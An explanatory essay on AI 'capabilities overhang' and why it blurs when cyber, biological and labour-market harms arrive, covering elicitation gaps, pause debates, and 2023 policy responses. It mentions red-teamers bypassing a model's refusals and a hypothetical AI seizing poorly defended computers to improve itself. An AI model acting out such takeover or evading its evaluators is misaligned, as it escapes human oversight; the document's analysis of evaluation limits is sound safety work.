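# Capabilities overhang and the timing of AI-enabled cyber, biological and labour-market harms

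## What a capabilities overhang is and why it obscures timing

A capabilities overhang is the gap between what existing AI systems could do and what anyone has so far demonstrated, released or put to use. That gap can close without anyone training a new system. A user who phrases a request differently, or a programmer who connects the model to a new tool, can make available an ability that no test had recorded. The date on which a developer finished a model is therefore of limited use in predicting when AI will help with a serious crime or start to put people out of work.

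Ethan Mollick (2026) describes a harmless case in *The Overhang*. Mollick, a business-school professor who writes a newsletter on AI, gave a copy of his forthcoming book to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already available to paying customers, and asked for a trailer. Without being told how to make one, the model used Blender, a demanding 3D modelling program, to build an animated scene, added voices and music, and delivered a film 45 minutes later. Mollick had not known until then that it could use Blender. OpenAI may have known, but developers are often unaware of what their models can do. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Jack Clark, a former OpenAI employee who had since co-founded its competitor Anthropic, wrote in issue 321 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea how far the model's abilities went, and that nobody knew all the ways it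 could be misused.

### How models get their abilities, and how people measure them

Developers train a large model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) gradually adjust to fit the patterns there. In post-training, which needs much less computing power, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used when the model is run. A model's capabilities can therefore change a good deal after pre-training ends.

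Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a request, and people often measure it in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. More of it lets a model write out intermediate steps, or try many times and keep the best result. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while one trained to reason before answering considered pencils and candles, then settled on coffee beans. More inference compute can also substitute for training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model must answer in a single pass, but perhaps 10^24, a hundredth as much, if the model can reason for longer and make repeated attempts.

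A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The same model can seem much more capable in a good coding scaffold than in a chat window.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and modify. Its developer cannot recall it or stop others from giving it more post-training or a better scaffold.

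Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They usually report one model's score on one run. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this systematically understates what people can get in practice, because different models answer different questions correctly and a user with some budget can sample several answers and choose among them.

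The time horizon, a newer measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out METR's procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve that predicts success from human task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run by itself. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. By November METR had updated the set, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a horizon of about a working week, doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own account of the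 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities which matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they had before, such as a search engine. A model could score very well on biology questions and still give a novice little uplift, if the novice could have looked up the same facts or would fail at the laboratory work anyway.

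### Four gaps under one name

People use the word "overhang" for four different gaps, frequently without specifying which.

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that someone could quickly turn to AI once a method or a decision allows it. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than using it once, so the chips behind one training run can then run a great many copies. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote that one training run could therefore take the world from nobody having a given level of AI ability to anyone with the model's weights running lots of it. The commenter also thought this use of "overhang" had become less common.

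Safety researchers mostly use "capabilities overhang" to mean the elicitation gap. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. The gap is the difference between a model's score in a given test and the best score it could reach with more of that work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, credits Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute with diagnosing the problem. Models that fail a task when first tested without tools often succeed after more elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on the score a model will achieve, but a score from a test with little elicitation is only a lower bound. A risk assessor who treats that lower bound as an upper bound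 will conclude that a model is safe when it has only been poorly tested.

*We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post by Gabriel of the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that if models have untapped abilities, a model may already be far past a capability threshold by the time a test shows that it has reached it. Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a developer or government has promised to add safeguards.

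Readers of the post disputed the size of the gap. One, writing when GPT-5 was current, guessed that it had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4 because reward-based post-training had already drawn out most of the easily reached abilities. This reader thought vast spending on inference might still reveal abilities six to twelve months early, but at an impractical price. Another said that models failed at difficult bugs because they lacked intelligence, which no scaffold could supply. Gabriel answered that in three years people would know much more about how to use today's models, as they had learned since GPT-3, and that failing to think of examples now proves little. The two sides may be describing different tasks. AI companies have spent heavily on drawing out coding ability because it earns money, so there may be little left to find. Nobody has the same commercial reason to find out how much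 a model could help with a biological weapon, and even the reader who thought the gap was stable found it plausible that serious effort would draw out considerably more help.

The release gap is the difference between a developer's strongest internal model and the models the public can use. Bengio and colleagues mention an unreleased OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025. A release gap distorts both the apparent level of progress and its apparent speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a METR investigation inside Anthropic. He writes that one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. With the internal models included, progress was about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

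The adoption gap is the difference between what released models can do and what people and firms use them for. OpenAI called this gap "immense" in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), and by the time of *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) it was calling the gap the capability overhang and campaigning to close it. Some of the gap is organisational. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reports that executives keep telling him of teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, inside companies that have seen no general boom. He attributes this to AI developers building for one person working alone with AI, while firms exist to coordinate many people.

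Some of the apparent overhang, though, may be ability that models do not have. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Bengio and colleagues note a similar "evaluation gap", in which test results overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out the complications of real work. Tests can therefore understate what a determined expert could do with a model and a good scaffold, and overstate what an ordinary office could do.

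A large adoption gap and a large elicitation gap call for nearly opposite responses. If people are leaving useful abilities unused, the sensible remedies are cheaper access, training and better products. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* calls for access together with "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. If testers are missing dangerous abilities, the sensible response is to test more thoroughly, set thresholds well short of the danger, and be more hesitant to publish weights. These remedies also conflict, because each new user or tool raises the chance that someone will stumble on an ability the testers missed.

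### From a trained model to a harm

Several things have to happen between the end of training and any damage. A developer trains a model that has some dangerous or disruptive ability. Someone elicits it. A person or firm with a motive, hostile or commercial, gains access and puts the ability to use. Then defences fail to stop the attack or, in the case of jobs, employers and public institutions fail to absorb the change. As a sum:

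date of harm = date training ends + elicitation delay + access delay + use delay + absorption delay

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, take a similar approach to deliberate misuse. They ask what a system can do, who might exploit it and how, and they propose barriers at several points: restricted access, secure storage of weights, and AI-assisted patching of critical infrastructure so that attacks fail even if the attacker has a capable model. They also concede that an attacker may put in much more effort than the developer's testers. An attacker may therefore discover a harmful capability before the developer does.

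The table gives each delay a low and a high value. All the numbers are invented.

| Step after training ends | Low (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone elicits the ability | 0 | 12 |
| An actor with a motive gains access | 1 | 9 |
| The actor puts it to use | 2 | 12 |
| Defences or institutions fail to absorb it | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 3 | 48 |

If training ends on 1 January 2027, the harm could arrive at any time from April 2027 to January 2031. Each delay is uncertain by at most 15 months, but together they make the arrival date uncertain by 45 months. If a forecaster knows only that training will end some time in 2027, the range widens by another year.

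The extremes are unlikely if the four delays are independent, since all four would have to be short together or long together. If each delay is also equally likely to take any value in its range, there is about a 90% chance that the harm comes between roughly 14 and 37 months after training, which is still a window of nearly two years. But real delays share causes, which makes the extremes more likely. When a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, hostile actors gain access at once and many more people begin experimenting with prompts and scaffolds, so the access and elicitation delays shrink together. If all four delays were perfectly correlated, the 90% window would widen to between 5 and 46 months.

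With the same invented numbers and independent delays, the chance that nothing has happened by month 18 is about 86%, even though the harm in this example is certain to come. Eighteen quiet months are therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. In reality harm is not certain, because police may catch the attacker or engineers may patch the software in time. An observer who has seen no harm so far cannot tell from that alone whether it is late or will never come.

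The steps also don't have to come in order. When a model is on general release, the people who might misuse it often have access before anyone has elicited the dangerous ability, and one discovery is then enough to start the remaining steps.

Delays can also shrink after release. In November 2025 OpenAI estimated that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fortyfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs an attacker $4,000 in computing one year costs $100 the next. Copying also shortens the wait for access. Clark described how Stanford researchers in 2023 spent about $600 training a small Meta model on the outputs of a much larger OpenAI model. The result matched the larger model in a blind comparison, winning 90 pairings to 89, though on a single, narrow test set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate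 that open-weight models now trail the best models by about three months on average. A forecast of harm made on the day of a model's release therefore needs revising whenever prices drop or a comparable open-weight model appears, even if the original model has not changed.

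## Before 2023: from spare hardware to hidden skills in language models

The idea of an overhang predates large language models and began as a claim about computers. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post on how fast an AI might improve itself, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared processors running at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky argued that because nobody knew how to make these machines think, the first people to find out might produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He called this a kind of hardware overhang.

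The post also imagines an AI whose planned improvements to itself would take another fifty years. It seizes poorly defended computers online and gains 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that made it only ten times faster at improving itself, the work would take five years instead of fifty. Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could predict the real pace mathematically. A reader objected that if he couldn't say how fast AI would improve, he had no grounds for ruling out a gentle pace. Yudkowsky answered that a gentle pace is unlikely because it covers only a narrow range of the possible speeds, and most of the others are either extremely slow or far too fast for people to keep up with. That may be right, but it is a judgement about odds based on very little data.

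### Why a late breakthrough might be abrupt

Two years later, Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. The "singularity" is the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. They started from a popular forecast that cheap chips would match the human brain by about 2040, human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and such an AI would soon improve itself far beyond that level. The accompanying paper, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), traced versions of this forecast to several well-known writers on AI, including Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff.

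Cheap hardware may not lead to working software. By Sandberg's count, hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress in AI may have depended on rare ideas that extra staff could not produce any sooner. Ten thousand researchers working for one year would probably not achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

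What happens after human-level AI arrives depends on whether hardware or ideas were holding it back. If it was hardware, the first such AI will need nearly all of the largest computer its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make chips. If it was ideas, chips will have kept getting cheaper in the meantime, and the world can immediately run a great many copies, or a few of them very fast. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the right idea arrives twenty years after the hardware was good enough, a budget that would once have paid for one copy will pay for about a thousand.

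So the more pessimistic someone is about software, the later and more abruptly they should expect AI to arrive. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that AI would arrive late and gradually. This is awkward for policy because decades of disappointing progress would make people feel safe while spare hardware accumulated, and few institutions would pay to maintain protections against something that still hadn't happened.

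Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, made the same argument under the name "computing overhang", adding that the copies could quickly outnumber the human population. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition that many later writers worked from. It also describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI is expensive to build and therefore rare.

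All of this assumes that the missing idea arrives more or less complete. If it arrives in stages, somebody will run a half-working method on the spare hardware first, and there will be several smaller jumps instead of one large one. Events since 2022 look more like the second case. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the resources that already existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could readily adapt the designs and factories to AI. Vast amounts of text were already in digital form. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, doubling about every five months. Much of the spare capacity was in factories rather than idle machines, so companies needed years and a great deal of money to use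 it, and by 2026 they were short of chips.

### Overhang as a reason not to pause

Deliberately stopping AI progress while chips keep improving should also create an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from December 2023, describes this worry before disputing it. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lift the ban completely. Developers could immediately use the better chips to train far larger models, and capabilities would leap back towards the old trend. Safety researchers would have had no new models to study for five years, and everyone else would have to absorb several years of change in a short time, so steady progress might have been safer.

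OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023 to defend the company's strategy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Altman wrote that reaching it sooner would probably make the later stages slower, "due to less of a compute overhang". It's unclear exactly what he meant by "compute overhang". *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that some of its writer's friends defined the term differently when asked. Their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this definition was useless, because very little hardware might be enough with good enough methods, and preferred to ask how quickly someone could scale up the largest training runs.

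Altman's argument also holds only if nobody deliberately increases the stock of chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that Altman himself planned to do so. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, calls the argument an excuse. It adds that racing might not prevent an overhang, because the chips used to train an AI can then run copies of it. An AI that needed a sizeable share of the world's computers might also discover how to run on far fewer.

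AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found one case in which an outside interruption led to faster growth afterwards. Land speed records stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and made little headway until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime, and once private builders could get jet engines, the records rose very quickly for two years, though never quite to the old trend. But record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, so a pause would also cut the investment that was supposed to create the overhang. Investors and students would move to other fields, and governments seldom repeal a ban completely. AI Impacts concluded that an overhang after a pause is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. That seems about right, given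 how few technologies have been banned outright and then fully released.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, makes a similar case and adds a point about time. A three-year pause helps a great deal if AI would otherwise have become dangerous within two years, even if progress afterwards is rapid. The pause would leave safety researchers worse off only if developers used up the whole overhang within months. The writer doubted that they could, because chips, algorithms, staff and supporting software all take time to build up. The same delay would help defenders if they used it to patch software or prepare for an outbreak.

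One reader replied that the first training run after a three-year pause could be about 32,000 times larger in effect. This assumed that, during the pause, chips would become 64 times better value, algorithms would improve by another factor of 64, and companies would become willing to spend eight times as much on a single run. The writer answered that this treats chip makers' plans as independent of what AI companies buy. Other readers thought the only achievable pause was a cap on the largest training runs, which would leave research on algorithms and the demand for running existing models almost untouched.

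Much of the dispute therefore depends on what is paused. The overhang argument against a broad halt is weak because such a halt would also hold back the inputs to AI progress, whereas a narrow cap would do little to hold them back and could leave a large overhang. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes neither side entirely. Under many of the model's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly just before full deployment, but Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

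In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) applied the same reasoning to the software around a model. The evaluation team that later became METR had asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to write about whether it should publish what it learned about language-model agents, which are models in a scaffold that lets them carry out a task in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a lot, the situation would be like dry tinder, because a small extra investment could suddenly make AI much more capable.

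The essay roughly estimates that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, might slow it by half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. Christiano considered anything from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible. A day of technical safety work might achieve twice as much when AI is very powerful as it does now. On those figures, the half-day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so Christiano was ambivalent about deliberately speeding up agents. Christiano thought publishing test results was much better, since people who underestimate a model take too few precautions with it. As a "wild guess", the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

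These numbers are guesses, as Christiano says, and the half-day gained could easily be a tenth of a day. Still, the argument shows a limit to the reply about chip investment. A pause in training reduces demand for new chips, but it doesn't stop anyone from writing a better scaffold or prompt for an existing model. That kind of overhang can keep growing, or be discovered, during a pause.

### Skills that only needed the right prompt

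Hidden skills had been turning up in language models since 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that they had trained to predict the next piece of text. They found that it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. If the prompt contains several solved problems followed by an unsolved one, the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers correctly 34% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 80% of the time with solved examples.

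*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), by Kojima and colleagues, later showed that a prompt could improve a model's reasoning without examples or retraining. The researchers took arithmetic word problems and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they used a second prompt to get the final number. With this method, the accuracy of an improved OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a problem set called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems.

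The wording mattered a lot. Starting the answer with "First," worked almost as well on MultiArith, while "Abracadabra!" slightly lowered the score. The usual explanation for the gain is extra inference compute. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. The trick did little for small models or for common-sense questions.

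People could have measured the effect of step-by-step reasoning sooner. According to Christiano, GPT-3 users discovered the technique independently several times within two months of the model's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed the technique before training it. The technique did not spread because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. Kojima and colleagues published their figures nearly two years later. Anyone relying on published scores would have dated arithmetic reasoning to 2022, although some of the ability was there in 2020.

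### Sudden jumps and partial credit

Prompting showed that a fixed model could do more than its scores suggested. A related dispute was whether dangerous abilities might appear without warning in larger models. Researchers already knew that a model's accuracy at predicting text improves smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power, but scores on particular tasks improved much less evenly. Even with examples, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten three-digit additions right, while the full-sized version got most of them right.

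In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that were true of, say, finding and exploiting software flaws, a developer might get no warning before training a dangerous model.

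Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Many of the tests in question gave credit only for a perfect answer, so a model that got two digits of a sum right scored the same as one that wrote nonsense. When the researchers gave partial credit, by counting how many digits had to change to correct an answer, the jump in addition scores became a smooth rise. They could then predict the jump in the original score from the partial-credit score.

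CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed both papers and found them less opposed than the publicity suggested. A US congressional committee had written that the second paper "debunked" the first, but Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual improvement. The Stanford researchers accepted that the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about, and they had devised their smoother measures after others had noticed the jumps. Finding such a measure in advance, for a task no model can yet do, is harder, and whether it can be done is still partly an open question.

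Arithmetic shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like the simulated network attack that the UK's AI Security Institute later used to test models. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*³². The last column of the table shows the chance of finishing if the model can notice each failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success.

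| Reliability of each step | Whole task, no recovery | Whole task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | more than 99% |

A test that gives credit for individual steps would show a modest rise from 90% to 99%, while a test of the whole task would show the same improvement as a jump from 3% to 72%. A scaffold that lets a model check its work and retry also takes it from 3% to 72%, without a larger model or any change in *p*, so an overhang can produce the same apparent jump as a new generation of models.

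Harm often depends on completing every step of a task. An intruder in a computer network or someone trying to make a pathogen may do no harm if they complete every step but the last. This is less true when a person can take over at the step where an AI model fails, and it may be least true of jobs. An employer whose software reliably does 28 of 32 steps can keep one worker for the other four and hire fewer people.

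Real steps are rarely independent, so the formula can predict too little success or too much. Suppose a model succeeds at every step of a 32-step task against nine targets in ten, but at none against the tenth, because it lacks the knowledge needed for that system. Its average step reliability is 90%, from which the formula predicts 3% success, but it completes the whole task 90% of the time. Now suppose 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds only 10% of the time. Average reliability is about 97%, from which the formula predicts 40% success, but the true rate is 10%. Early mistakes can also make later steps harder, for instance by alerting a defender.

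Attackers may also get more than one attempt. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, about twenty attempts give even odds of at least one success. A tester who ran the task five times would most likely see five failures. Multiplying step scores together therefore helps explain why jumps happen, but forecasting a particular jump requires running the whole task many times with the best scaffold available.

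When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, nobody had done this for most of the things it might be able to do. Clark warned that week that nobody knew all the ways people could misuse the model, and wrote that it had "a capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. GPT-4 did much better than earlier models on hard benchmarks and could take in images and far longer texts, so there were many combinations that no one had tried. Clark called the applications shown so far "comparatively dumb" and expected users to discover cleverer ones together over the following months and years.

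## 2023 and early 2024: the first dated warnings reach legislators

On 25 July 2023, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might help people carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in causing such harm require specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, the models he expected by then could fill in all of them.

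Three years without an attack would not refute this estimate of ability, because an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a motive. A model's refusal to help would not refute it either, because the estimate applied only if safeguards were missing. Testing it would require removing a model's safeguards and finding out how far people without the expertise could get with its help.

### The evidence behind the date

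Amodei based the forecast partly on growth in training resources. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 times over two years at the slow end and 8,000 times over three years at the fast end. That range is very wide for a forecast Amodei called a "straightforward extrapolation", and nobody had a formula for converting either number into skill at biology.

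The other basis was a set of tests that Anthropic described the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it could do. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who worked on a version of its model without the monitoring used on its public products and learned to get round the model's refusals. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were uncommon in most, but not all, of the areas they studied, and there were signs that larger models did better.

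Anthropic thought the effect on a real attacker was probably small at the time but growing fairly fast. It had not measured the effect, and its list of experiments still to run included a comparison between a model and a search engine. This comparison is the basic test of uplift. Without it, a model's expert-level answers cannot show how much closer anyone is to a weapon. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* later reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift in a small controlled study, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

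Amodei gave the Senate the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered any senator a private briefing and wrote that the officials and researchers he had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Anthropic had a good reason for this secrecy, since a full account of which steps a model can fill in would help the very people the company was worried about. But because of the secrecy, outside scientists could not repeat the tests, and legislators who read only the public testimony could not tell whether two years was a better estimate than ten.

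### What senators did with it

Speakers at the hearing dropped some of the estimate's conditions. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that a number of the witnesses had put some of the most severe biological dangers two years away, possibly less. Under questioning, Amodei described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", which is stronger than the "substantial risk" in his written statement. At the end, he told Congress to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

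Blumenthal then said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

Blumenthal wanted a new agency, licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, and testing by independent experts. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House the week before, and he called them unspecific and unenforceable. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, was more worried about who would control the technology. He got Amodei to confirm that press reports of a $300 million Google investment in Anthropic, for at least a tenth of the company, were broadly correct. Other senators asked about faked election videos, telephone scams and musicians' livelihoods. The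 senators spent little of the afternoon on how Anthropic had arrived at its date.

Amodei's date, though rough, did help show whether a policy would come too late. He pointed out that moving chip production to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, longer than his estimate for the biological risk, and argued that the move had to happen faster.

Blumenthal came closest to questioning the method. He contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's apparent use of graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed great expertise, but wanted rules that regulators could revise, because a test that seems reliable may turn out not to be. He also said it was hard to detect everything harmful a model could do without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". He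 expected testers to pass at least one model that later proved unsafe.

Amodei was describing the elicitation gap, even though his main request was that legislators require new models to pass safety tests before release. He therefore also asked for money for research on measurement, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, oversee it. Without good measurement, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Congress did not pass a licensing law.

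### Britain builds a body to run the tests

The British government had less power over the leading developers, nearly all of them American, and put its effort into finding out what their models could do. It published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, shortly before hosting a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Frontier AI* warned that models might be more capable than tests indicated, because researchers and users kept finding abilities that testing before release had missed. It added that better elicitation needs little computing power, so many different people could improve a model once they had access to it.

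The paper was also more cautious than Amodei about biology. Three months after the Senate hearing, it was still unclear whether models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because public studies did not yet control for what people could do with those tools alone.

Britain, the United States, China and 25 other countries signed a declaration at the summit, SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories gave developers of the most powerful models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not set a date or a level of capability at which anyone had to act.

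The more lasting result was the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its mission, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. This is a sensible aim for a government that cannot judge whether forecasts such as Amodei's two to three years are right, because officials could hire people to test each new model and revise their view as results came in.

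The Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023) predicted that a handful of companies would finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could be another significant jump in capability. The AI Safety Institute grew out of the taskforce. By early 2024 it had 23 technical researchers, planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models for harmful capabilities before release.

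A testing body can only examine models that already exist and that developers let it see, and its results are subject to the same elicitation gap as anyone else's. The government's analysts thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into private companies' progress.

### The United States requires reports

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The order required companies to tell the federal government when they were developing certain very large models, how they protected the models' weights, and what their red teaming had found. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry.

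The order defined the models of concern partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. It also included models that someone could easily modify to gain such abilities. But a company can't apply that definition to a model it has not yet trained, and there was no agreed test to apply afterwards. The UK government noted in a companion to the Bletchley discussion paper that universally agreed measures of particularly dangerous characteristics did not yet exist.

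The order used training compute as the measure until the Commerce Department worked out something better. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts and check it against records of chip use, and models trained with more compute are usually more capable across a wide range of tasks. The threshold was also high enough to exempt small companies and universities. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of that amount.

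For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models learn from narrower data and are generally much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them, even though they could still be relevant to weapons. According to the Bletchley discussion paper, such tools could already generate new proteins with simple functions, and their developers often published them openly, which makes safeguards hard to maintain.

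Both triggers are based on training compute, most of which a developer uses before anyone improves the model in other ways. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the higher threshold. It then uses another 1% for post-training in biology, and customers later connect the model to laboratory software. The total has barely changed, so the company still has nothing to report, even if the model is now far more useful to an attacker. The lower threshold would not apply either, because the model's training data is still mostly ordinary text. Neither trigger includes inference compute, which can substitute for training.

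A fixed threshold also weakens with time. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei told the Senate, after three years a developer needs only an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, to match a model that once took 10^26. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would collect reports on a growing number of harmless models. The government still learned from the reports who was training the largest models, and the required test results could reveal some later improvements in those models, but reporting could not provide a warning about models that stayed below the threshold.

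President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Amodei's two-to-three-year window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so the federal reporting rule ended six months before the period when it might have been most useful.

### What "unlikely" meant

In October 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The document defines "unlikely" as a chance of 25% to 35%. If there were a 30% chance of a £1 billion loss, a precaution certain to prevent it would be worth up to £300 million.

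The analysts did not define full automation. The term might cover an AI that breaks into a poorly protected test network by itself, or it might require reliable attacks on well-defended companies. It's also unclear whether the estimate covers what a model could do in a laboratory or only what criminals would do with one, and whether "by 2025" means the beginning or the end of that year. Two people could therefore look at the same events in 2025 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true. An attack can do plenty of damage even if a hacker still has to carry out some of the steps.

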